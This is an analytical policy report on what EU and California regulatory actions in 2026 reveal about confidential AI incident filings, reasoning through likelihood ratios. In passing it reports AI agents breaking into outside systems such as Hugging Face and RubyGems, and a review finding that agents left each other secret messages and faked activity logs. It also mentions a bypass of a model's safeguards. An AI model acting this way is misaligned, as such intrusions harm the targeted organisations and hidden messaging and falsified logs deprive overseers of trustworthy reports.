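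Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, would not say when OpenAI's report arrived. The date matters because the Act requires reports "without undue delay", and Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks before confirming it. Regnier said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that developers must be "quite precise and accurate about the measures" they plan to take. Euractiv described this as a warning to the whole industry.

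The remark is weak evidence that officials found the report's corrective measures inadequate, since satisfied officials would have less reason to dwell on them. But a spokesperson avoiding a question about lateness could easily bring up corrective measures just because the Act requires reports to cover them. A likelihood ratio much above 1.5 would therefore be hard to defend.

Regnier used stronger language at the daily press briefing on 11 September, saying that it was high time for the providers "to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously spoken publicly of recalls in connection with specific incidents. But Regnier was answering a journalist's question and describing powers already in the Act. In Fearon's terms, the statement did not tie the Commission's hands,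 because it set no deadline and named no condition that would trigger a recall.

On the day of that briefing, independent researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. A week later a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that OpenAI had not submitted a formal incident report. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a report is confidential or was never filed, and this was the year's clearest official statement that one had not been filed.

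The AI Office's contacts with OpenAI may still have given it all the information a formal report would have contained. The missing report also does not establish a breach. Euractiv's opening sentence treats a report as required by EU rules, but the article later says the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. The facts were also in dispute. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claims about attempts to exploit security flaws.

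Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly, since the one incident it clearly reported is probably the most serious known. If so, a filing from OpenAI is good evidence that an incident was severe. But if Reuters was right about the wiki, OpenAI reported a fairly mild incident and did not report one that may have been worse. That would suggest OpenAI files when it has already admitted an incident publicly, in which case a foreign observer would learn little from the existence of a filing that newspapers had not already reported. Three incidents, one of them disputed, are too few to choose between these explanations.

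### Why being asked need not mean a worse filing

The AI Office's first requests for information, sent on 24 August, were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. They were a first step. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine for failing to respond, Euractiv explains. A second request to the same company would therefore be much better evidence of a problem than the first.

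Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission's safety questions covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Most of these questions are routine. The one about AI systems stealing a model is more unusual, but July's headlines were probably enough to prompt it without a confidential source.

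Observers can learn more from the Commission's choice of recipients than from its questions. Cornelißen cites a report by the Brussels news agency Agence Europe that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. This fits Virkkunen's remark that close dialogue had spared some providers a request.

This selection rule can reverse the usual inference. Suppose an observer thinks any given developer has a 10 percent chance of having a serious matter in its files that the public doesn't know about. Such matters tend to prompt dialogue, so suppose 80 percent of developers with one are in close dialogue with the Office, compared with 40 percent of the rest. Suppose also that the Office sends a first request to 90 percent of the developers outside the dialogue and to 10 percent of those in it. A developer with a serious matter then has a 26 percent chance of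 receiving a request, and any other developer has a 58 percent chance, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.45. The observer's estimate should fall to about 5 percent for a developer that received the request and rise to about 16 percent for one that did not.

The figures are invented, and dialogue may depend more on a company's size or goodwill than on its problems. If dialogue is unrelated to problems, the ratio returns to 1 and an observer can't infer anything about severity from the August list. Either way, a ministry would have been wrong to treat the list as a ranking of dangerous developers.

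In the same week, the AI Office also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. Euractiv reports that the office contacted developers that had not published the required form about their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Receiving a copyright request was therefore good evidence of a gap in what a company had disclosed. The other requests that week used the same legal instrument, but the office did not choose their recipients for having fallen short.

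### October's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

Virkkunen named companies in October. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a dpa-AFX news agency report of 9 October, says the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) adds that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. A government whose own developers received requests has an advantage, because it may be able to ask them what the questions were. If every recipient got much the same questions, that government would know what a routine request looks like and could recognize an unusual one.

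Also on 9 October, Virkkunen spoke to the Act's Scientific Panel. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports her account of the first requests, which went to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered three topics. One was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A speech in Dublin on 14 October listed security, external evaluation and monitoring of use, essentially the same topics as in August.

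The panel's agenda that day was more informative about subject matter. The panel's official page, the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, records a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, "monitorability" (how well people can follow what a model is doing) and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The incidents were public knowledge, but press coverage of July's break-ins does not by itself explain why the meeting covered the other two topics. Filings or private dialogue might explain it, but so might published research, which the panel's members follow as part of their work. The meeting is therefore moderate evidence at best that developers had reported something on either topic.

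Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents, and that the Office sent its requests after judging those documents insufficient. This is the only reported judgment about adequacy. Sending requests for that reason would be an escalation, but this is a journalist's account, and Virkkunen's published remarks do not repeat it. Even if the report is accurate, the Office judged the documents, not the companies' safeguards. A developer could fix everything and still submit too thin an account of an accident, or could describe terrible safeguards fully and candidly.

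What can be inferred from these requests depends on when they were sent. If OpenAI and Anthropic received the same questionnaire in August as other leading developers, Virkkunen's October remarks only named two of the recipients. If the requests went to them later, because months of dialogue had failed to satisfy the Office, they are evidence about those two companies in particular. Inside IT's report can be read as placing both companies among the August recipients, and the topics hadn't changed. But Stanciuc, drawing on Bloomberg, dates the requests to October and says the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organization in the EU. Those follow-up questions about particular incidents, together with Virkkunen's August remark about close dialogue, make the later date more likely.

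In the earlier invented figures, a developer in close dialogue had an 18 percent chance of having an undisclosed grave matter. Suppose the Office later sends such a developer a formal request with probability 0.6 if there is a grave matter and 0.3 if there isn't. The second figure is high because bad publicity alone could prompt a request. A request then raises the estimate from 18 to 31 percent, which makes it mildly worrying in October even though it was mildly reassuring in August.

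Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these might open that month or in January. A spokesperson responded that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' replies, as Stanciuc recounts. This confirmed that two more confidential filings existed. Formal proceedings would be the first action in this record that officials took after reading such replies, and so the first that could depend closely on what the replies contain.

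The table grades each action as evidence about a filing.

| Date (2026) | Visible action | Existence | Subject | Severity | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 26 August | Commission confirms OpenAI's report on Hugging Face | Strong | Strong | Weak | None |
| 24–26 August | First safety requests, recipients unnamed | Strong for future answers, weak for past incident reports | Moderate | None | None |
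| Early September | Commission reportedly confirms a report on the wiki | Disputed | Strong, if the report exists | Weak | None |
| Early September | "Tick-box" remark | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| 11 September | Spokesperson mentions recalls | None | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| 18 September | Commission says OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems | Strong, that none existed | Not applicable | Weak | None |
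| 9 October | Scientific Panel's special meeting | Weak | Moderate | Weak | None |
| 9–14 October | Virkkunen names OpenAI and Anthropic and describes the requests | Strong for future answers | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| 14 October | Press report that voluntary documents were insufficient | Strong | Strong | Weak | Moderate for the documents, weak for the safeguards |
| 4 December | Commission says it is assessing replies | Strong | Strong | Weak | None until it acts |

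The evidence is weakest on severity because the public already knew about the incidents from other sources. GovAI observes that people learned of the recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators. None of the AI Office's requests or statements in this record revealed a previously unknown incident.

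### How the news changed as it travelled

Foreign observers often read about a regulator's actions second-hand and in translation, and an account can change a lot within a week. One example is Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), roughly "Unreleased AI models come into the law's view", a Chinese legal commentary by Zhang Ying that the technology site republished on 3 September. It says Virkkunen confirmed on 29 August that the AI Office had sent formal requests to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other AI suppliers. It adds that the first request reportedly focused on systemic risk and was aimed at the summer's loss-of-control incidents.

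Virkkunen's confirmation had appeared three days earlier and named no companies. Euractiv's figure of more than 30 referred to the separate questions about copyright. The commentary therefore appears to have merged the two sets of requests. Huxiu acknowledges that the Commission had not published a full list, but presents the three famous names as fact.

A Chinese official who relied on this version would have misjudged both the scale and the target of the safety questions. Sending them to more than 30 companies would suggest a broad inspection of the industry, and including OpenAI and Anthropic in August would suggest a direct response to their accidents. However, the Commission may have left both out at that stage because it was already talking to them. The commentary also omits OpenAI's report to the AI Office about Hugging Face, the best-established confidential filing of the summer.

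The confusion also appeared outside China. In Cornelißen's timeline, the first formal requests went to more than 30 providers, although the article then quotes Regnier distinguishing a strand on safety and security from one on copyright and transparency. Inside IT also blurs the two, possibly because the questions about systemic risk were, by Mätzler's description, added to a more general request. If the AI Office sent everything in one mailing, counting all the recipients together is understandable, but it is still wrong to say that all of them were asked about systemic risk.

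The terms used for the procedure also changed from report to report. Euronews wrote in October that the EU was "investigating" the two developers. A day later, *EU ermittelt* (2026), an article by the German IT firm ctsd, reported that the Commission was opening formal proceedings. Seven weeks after that, the Commission said it had only sent requests. The article also confused the July break-in with a different security incident at Hugging Face in June 2024. Bot Mutiny kept the more cautious term "information requests", but its summary of Virkkunen's Dublin speech said she had named OpenAI and Anthropic as the recipients. Constantin points out that she named neither company in the speech.

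Small differences in wording like these can change an estimate substantially. Opening formal proceedings is a more serious step than asking a question, and an observer who believed ctsd would have given October's news far too much weight. The text of Virkkunen's speeches was public, so a ministry could have caught most of these errors in an afternoon.

### Supervision that leaves no public trace

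Formal requests are a minor part of what the AI Office does. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, cites guidance in which the AI Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first tool for assessing compliance and clarifying questions. In these informal exchanges, the Office can raise a concern with a developer and settle it without using its legal powers, though it may use them if the dialogue doesn't resolve the concern. According to the guidance, the dialogues would continue after 2 August and might intensify.

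The public therefore mostly learns about issues that dialogue failed to settle and companies that were never in dialogue. A developer could tell the AI Office about an alarming test result and satisfy officials by agreeing to extra safeguards, and foreign observers would see none of it. The better the dialogues work, the less outsiders can learn from the public record about how serious the problems were. They know about the close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic because officials chose to mention it.

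The AI Office's limited staff is another reason for its silence. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*, published by Agence Europe, reported the Office's staffing before its full powers began. In late July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. A team that small cannot formally pursue every worrying filing. Its silence about a developer may mean that the filing was reassuring, that a dialogue is under way, or that nobody has had time to read the filing properly. A full evaluation of one model would take up an especially large share of the team's time.

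Even a public finding that a developer's safeguards were adequate would be hard to interpret. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that the AI Office enforces definitions it has little power over, and that developers still partly decide for themselves what counts as compliance or as frontier safety. They also choose when to stop testing, without having to disclose that as a decision. Two developers could both satisfy the Office after meeting quite different standards, so a foreign government could not safely treat approval of one as equivalent to approval of the other.

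### Whether the Act covers unreleased models

The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers testing. Huxiu's commentary bases the case against on three of the Act's definitions. A general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A "provider" is a company that places a model on the market under its own name, and "placing on the market" means first making a model available in the EU. Together, these definitions suggest that a provider's duties, including reporting serious incidents, begin when a model is released. Zhang writes that the model that broke into Hugging Face was for internal research and that OpenAI never planned to release it. According to Constantin, lawyers who spoke out in October reached a similar conclusion based on the Act's research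 exemption.

The case in favour is that OpenAI and Anthropic already sell advanced models in the EU and must assess and reduce the systemic risks these pose. Stanciuc reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

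Zhang observes that developers usually build a leading model by further training an existing one, so it can be hard to say where a released model ends and an unreleased one begins. Zhang uses this to argue that the Act has a gap and that lawmakers should regulate the training process. A regulator could instead use it to argue that an experimental version is part of a model already on the market.

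The text seems to favour the narrower reading for a model that is truly separate and never intended for sale. The broader reading looks stronger where the incident exposes a weakness in how a company manages risk across all its models. OpenAI's report of the Hugging Face incident doesn't show which reading is correct, because a company may report out of caution. GovAI notes that California officials said the same incident fell short of that state's threshold, but they were applying a different definition.

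An observer can infer more from a missing report if the Act clearly covers unreleased models, which is the point in dispute. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an incident at a developer was grave, and the Commission says that the developer filed no report. If the Act clearly covers unreleased models and the developer usually obeys it, the chance of no report might be 10 percent after a grave incident and 95 percent after a minor one. The chance that the incident was grave then falls to about 1 percent. If the Act does not cover such models and reporting is voluntary, the chance of no report might be 60 percent after a grave incident and 97 percent after a minor one, and the chance that the incident was grave falls only to about 6 percent.

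The lack of a report on RubyGems was even harder to interpret. OpenAI disputed what its agents had done, and the threshold for a "serious incident" was unclear even for a model that the Act plainly covers. The events took place in May, when the reporting duty already applied to providers of newer models but the AI Office could not yet enforce it. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such incidents. While that remains true, a missing report is better evidence of how a company reads the law than of how dangerous the incident was. If the Commission opens formal proceedings over the July incidents, it will have to say whether the Act applied to them, and observers will then have reason to revisit what they concluded from the missing RubyGems report.

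## What California's inquiries, silence and rule changes revealed in 2026

By late August, the European Commission had confirmed that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to Brussels. California's closest equivalent was an exchange at a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026.

### An indirect answer

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, asked Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services whether any reports had come through the SB 53 portal. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Snow replied that the Office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the summer's incidents and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, but he did not answer yes or no. He had already told the committee that the incidents came to light through voluntary public disclosure, not a legal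 duty to report.

Together these remarks make it very likely that the Office had no mandatory report about Hugging Face at that point, but they don't rule out a voluntary one. They also don't show whether the portal held anything else. It should have, because developers also use it to submit their internal-use summaries. SB 53 took effect in January, so on the default three-month schedule the largest developers would have owed two rounds of summaries by August. Snow said only that the Office "can receive" them, though a simple "yes" would have been true and reassuring.

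The non-answer is still weak evidence that an incident report was filed. An exemption from the public records law lets an agency refuse a request for documents, but it doesn't obviously stop an official from saying that a portal is empty, so Snow probably had some choice. An official with an empty portal also has a reason to dodge, however, because the state had presented SB 53 as its answer to this kind of event. If an official would dodge 80 percent of the time with an incident report and 60 percent of the time without one, an observer who had put the chance of a report at 20 percent should raise it to 25 percent.

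Bauer-Kahan's uncertainty may be the better clue. She chaired the committee that had analysed the bill, yet she said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it. CalMatters (2025) expected the Office to share incident reports with the legislature, perhaps with trade secrets removed. If the Office had received a grave report and shared it with legislators, she would have been more likely than most to know. Snow also said that after the incidents the Office had briefed developers on their reporting duties and scheduled more briefings. An agency with a steady flow of good reports would have less need to do this.

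### Why the break-ins did not require a report

Most of SB 53's reporting duty depends on death, injury or enormous damage, and nobody claimed that the summer's break-ins had caused any of these. A spokesperson for the Office told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The site's reporter Pho (2026) found in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law also had not covered the later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta or OpenAI's use of a German website.

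The incidents that led to formal questions in Brussels could all have happened without requiring a filing in California. So a foreign observer who somehow learned that California received no incident reports that summer would have learned almost nothing about how safe the summer was.

A second gap is that SB 53 defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them, so a model trained with less can break into a company's systems without its developer having to report it to the state. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told the hearing that one of the models in her company's incidents was not a frontier model.

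The state's reading is less secure for the law's deception category, which requires increased catastrophic risk but no injury. The California State Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), omits that category from its summary of the duty to report. Later in August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their review of the OpenAI incident. According to Pho, it found that OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

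A lawyer could argue that this was deception as the law describes it. The statute exempts tests designed to elicit such behaviour, but OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills rather than their honesty. It is harder to say whether the conduct raised catastrophic risk enough to qualify. OpenAI's witness at the hearing, John Lindsay, said he could not yet give a legal classification because the investigation was unfinished. Snow's remark about the threshold is best read as the Office's view of the facts available in early August, and OpenAI may have filed a report once it knew more.

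### Two agencies

In California, developers file with the Office of Emergency Services, but the Attorney General enforces the law, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The AI Office does both jobs. California's sharing rule, summarized in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), implies that the Attorney General can hold incident reports but does not require the Office of Emergency Services to pass them on. An alarming report leads to a lawsuit only if that office recognizes the problem and tells the Attorney General, who must then decide to act.

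This division makes the Attorney General's actions weaker evidence about filings. Suppose that during a well-publicized incident, an attorney general opens a public inquiry with probability 0.6 after seeing an alarming report and 0.3 otherwise. If every alarming report reached the Attorney General, an inquiry would have a likelihood ratio of 2 and raise the estimated probability that such a report exists from 10 percent to 18 percent. If the Office passes on only half of them, the chance of an inquiry when an alarming report exists falls to 0.45, the ratio falls to 1.5, and the estimate rises only to 14 percent. Inaction also becomes less reassuring, lowering the estimate to 8 percent instead of 6 percent.

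### The subpoena to OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in September, after the Hugging Face incident. He served an investigative subpoena on the company on 30 September and announced it the next day. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an investigation of "incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI" and its models, and says the department was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that the subpoena sought details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose.

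Other states can help show whether a filing prompted California's action, because their attorneys general don't receive SB 53 filings. In early August, 15 of them told OpenAI to preserve its records, in a letter that relied on "facts already in the public record" (quoted in MLex, 2026). Later that month, Alabama opened an investigation under its consumer protection laws (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Its subpoena defines the incident by reference to two public web pages, one by OpenAI and one by Hugging Face, and extends the definition to any similar intrusion that July (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

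California's subpoena can be explained without any filing if officials who had no access to the filings did much the same thing more than a month earlier. An attorney general in the company's home state might have had a 70 percent chance of acting on the news alone and an 85 percent chance after also seeing an alarming report. If the Office forwards half of such reports, the subpoena raises the estimated probability that one was filed from 10 percent to only 11 percent.

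If a filing problem prompted the subpoena, the report may have been missing, since Bonta need not share the Office's view of the threshold and might think the deception category applied. A thin report would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary one, because SB 53 requires only a short statement and any serious investigator would want more. An alarming report is the least supported explanation, because it would have given Bonta a reason to act before Alabama did, but he acted afterward.

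The announcement's wording doesn't help much, because it refers to "incidents" in the plural and the public already knew of several by the end of September. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity risks from OpenAI's models, which the same headlines could have prompted. Duball also notes reports from a day earlier that a federal inquiry into OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate. If the subpoena became public, its text could show whether the attorney general had asked about anything that journalists had not described.

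In November Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A lawsuit costs the state far more than a subpoena and risks a public defeat, so it is better evidence that officials believe they have found something. But the suit came about seven weeks after the subpoena, and officials may have found it in documents that OpenAI handed over in response. Those documents would also be confidential, but an observer could not infer from them whether OpenAI had filed anything with the Office of Emergency Services.

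### The Midas Project's allegation

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year. The law requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In its framework, published in May, OpenAI said it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing tiers for any of them.

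OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under a separate document, its Preparedness Framework, which according to the Midas Project has no category for loss of control. It is easy to verify that the tiers are missing, but less clear that this is a violation, because OpenAI could have assigned tiers internally without publishing them. That defence is weakened by the law's requirement that companies also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for their models, which the explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* points out.

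Neither Bonta nor the Office appears to have responded publicly to the allegation. Bonta's October announcement mentioned monitoring compliance across the industry, but described this as continuing work and did not tie it to a particular complaint. His silence is poor evidence that the allegation was wrong, since prosecutors often don't comment on cases they are still considering.

For a foreign observer, the allegation matters mainly because it required no confidential material. Anyone could compare the framework with the published model documents. If the state had fined OpenAI over the missing tiers, the fine would have been evidence about the company's public documents but would have revealed almost nothing about its filings. The one indirect link is that if OpenAI had not assessed loss of control for a model, its internal-use summary might have had little to report on that danger, and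 a short filing would then look the same as a reassuring one.

### Reading new rules backwards

SB 53's supporters intended it to produce evidence for later rules, as the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others explains. If it does, a foreign observer might infer that where California tightens a rule, filings have probably exposed a gap. Three proposals in the second half of 2026 tested this inference.

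OpenAI moved first, asking California on 21 August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It had lobbied against the law a year earlier. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including a wider definition of reportable incidents. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) describes the order as a response to growing public alarm. The agencies' recommendations came out on 18 November. Neither the order nor the recommendations changed the law by themselves.

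Each of the main ideas has a public source that could explain it without any filing.

| Proposed change | Who proposed it in 2026 | Public source that could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of models during training and evaluation | OpenAI | The Hugging Face incident |
| Reporting of more kinds of incident | Governor's order; November recommendations | The summer's incidents and the August hearing |
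| Ability to shut models down in an emergency | Governor's order; November recommendations | SB 1047, a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 |
| Independent checks on developers | Governor's order; November recommendations | SB 1047 |
| Power to cap AI systems' design of their own successors | November recommendations | Public debate, including the Carnegie report eight days earlier |

The shutdown power and the independent checks cannot have come from SB 53 filings, because legislators proposed them before SB 53 existed. Filings might have changed Newsom's mind about them, but he also had an obvious public reason to change it, and his critics were already telling reporters that his veto had been a mistake.

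The order sought to widen the reporting duty to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent break-ins. There would have been little reason to add these incidents if developers already had to report them. The proposal is therefore good evidence that the state lacked mandatory reports on them, whereas regulators' actions are usually read as evidence of what filings contain. The gap became visible because newspapers covered incidents that the law had not required anyone to report to the state.

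OpenAI's request is a poor guide to what the company knew. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past an outsider's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition closely fits the Hugging Face incident but doesn't obviously fit the wiki incident, which OpenAI confirmed two weeks later after reportedly knowing about it for weeks. An observer who took the wording as a list of the company's private worries would have missed the wiki incident.

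OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons. An expert quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) suggested that new duties could burden smaller competitors and that the request could improve OpenAI's standing with regulators and investors. OpenAI had already paid for much of the security work it wanted the law to require.

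Lobbying explains less of the governor's order. OpenAI's request came four weeks earlier and also concerned incidents during testing, but the order went well beyond it, and OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, the earlier bill with a shutdown requirement. The midterms could explain the timing of the order, which came less than seven weeks before them. They explain the recommendations less well, since these came out two weeks after the vote, although the deadline in Newsom's order had largely fixed that date. Politics certainly shaped the presentation, since Newsom contrasts the state's plans with Donald Trump's failure to regulate in his announcement. Press coverage seems the best single explanation, because it accounts for both the timing and the choice of incidents.

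Two details in the November announcement could still come from confidential sources. One is its reference to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. That seems like more than the handful of well-known cases, and the agencies had consulted the Office of Emergency Services. But the state read the reporting duty as not covering break-ins like these, so the number is unlikely to come from mandatory filings. It could come from voluntary briefings, or from counting each affected organization as a separate incident. An analyst could check by counting every incident that developers and researchers had disclosed by 18 November. The question would be worth pursuing only if that total fell far short of the "dozens" in the announcement.

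The other detail is the proposed power to cap recursive self-improvement, which Kuang's account of the September order doesn't mention. Companies would do this work internally, so the internal-use summaries are the one California filing likely to describe it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a recent summary reported worrying progress of this kind. If the agencies would propose a cap with probability 0.5 after such a summary and 0.35 without one, the proposal raises the estimate to 26 percent. The 0.35 has to be fairly high because researchers, company leaders and the Carnegie report were all discussing the danger openly.

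### What a foreign government could conclude

A ministry could be fairly confident that OpenAI neither owed nor filed a mandatory report about Hugging Face before the August hearing, at least as the state then read the law. It could not be as confident about the whole year or about voluntary reports. It should also be a little less sure that the scheduled internal-use summaries were arriving than it would be from the statute alone, since neither the official responsible for the portal nor the legislator asking about it would say that they were.

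California's actions revealed very little about what the confidential filings were about. The subpoena and the lawsuit followed topics already in the news, and the proposed cap on self-improvement is at best a faint hint about the contents of the summaries. A ministry could reasonably use that hint to choose a question for its next meeting with American officials, but not to justify restricting a model.

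Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit shows that he considers OpenAI's public safety claims deceptive, a serious accusation that may fail in court. The Office of Emergency Services, which reads the filings, has not published a judgment on whether any developer's safeguards are adequate, and SB 53 doesn't require it to.

California's actions revealed least about how severe a risk was. In September, a ministry worried about OpenAI's newest model, Astra, would have learned more from the company's website, where OpenAI had placed the model in its highest risk category for cyberattacks.

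## What suspensions, withdrawals and fines reveal

SB 53 gives California no power to take a model offline, and the AI Office had not used its power to do so by early December 2026. Other authorities have cut off AI services several times since 2023. The most drastic order so far revealed less about any confidential filing than a far smaller one that came with a short explanation. A foreign ministry might expect the drastic order to be excellent evidence, since a regulator seems unlikely to stop millions of people using a product unless it has found something serious.

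### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The model was built on the more powerful Mythos 5, with safeguards to keep ordinary users from reaching Mythos's hacking abilities. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, which used export controls to bar it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, even inside the United States. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court brief by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued for the government's records. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

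The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department fairly regularly sends private "is-informed" letters telling exporters that they now need a licence, mostly for semiconductors and chipmaking equipment going to China. Such letters are normally kept secret, so the secrecy didn't show how serious the matter was.

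The first account of the reasons for the directive came from Anthropic, whose *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details but that officials seemed to be worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, called the flaw narrow and said other public models had the same capability.

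David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave a very different account. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks claimed a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a dangerous bypass, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. If this is right, the order is evidence of a disagreement as well as a danger. Had Anthropic agreed to fix the flaw quietly, foreign observers might never have heard of it.

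Outsiders had other theories about the order, none of which involved a document that Anthropic had filed. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some saw it as punishment, because the company had refused the Pentagon's contract terms and the Pentagon had declared it a "supply chain risk" in March. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security. Others thought the government had simply believed Anthropic's warnings about Mythos.

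Reporters soon obtained the letter, but it clarified little. Reuters wrote that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models (republished as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Bloomberg saw the same letter and found no explanation in it of why the restrictions were necessary (News Times' version, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Charlie Bullock, who had also read it, called it mostly "legalese" in the post *BIS's legal theory for ordering Anthropic to shut down Fable access*.

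Both news agencies may have been right. In a congressional letter of 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked Commerce to confirm that it had relied on a rule about "military intelligence end use" and to give the factual basis for applying it. An official using that rule would have to mention military intelligence, whether the real worry was Chinese spies, a faulty safeguard or a troublesome company. A reason the law requires the regulator to give therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 among those explanations, meaning that it does little to distinguish them.

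Officials held confidential material about Fable 5. Anthropic says it spent weeks before the launch testing the model's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government then approved the release.

That approval changes what an observer can infer from the order. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the pre-release material already showed a serious weakness. After an outside company demonstrates a bypass, officials might issue an order with probability 0.5 if the material showed such a weakness and 0.3 if it did not. The order raises the estimate to 29 percent. But officials would have been less likely to approve the release if the material showed a serious weakness, say with probability 0.3 rather than 0.9. Counting the approval as well lowers the estimate to 12 percent.

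The lower figure relies on an anonymous source who had reason to defend Anthropic. Still, the order came three days after the launch and followed an outside demonstration, so it probably reflected something officials had just learned. The order was therefore poor evidence of what Anthropic had told them earlier.

### What the restoration implied

Lutnick partly reversed the order on 26 June. In a letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Regulators rarely state explicitly that safeguards are adequate, though this judgment covered only those partners. The letter didn't mention Fable 5.

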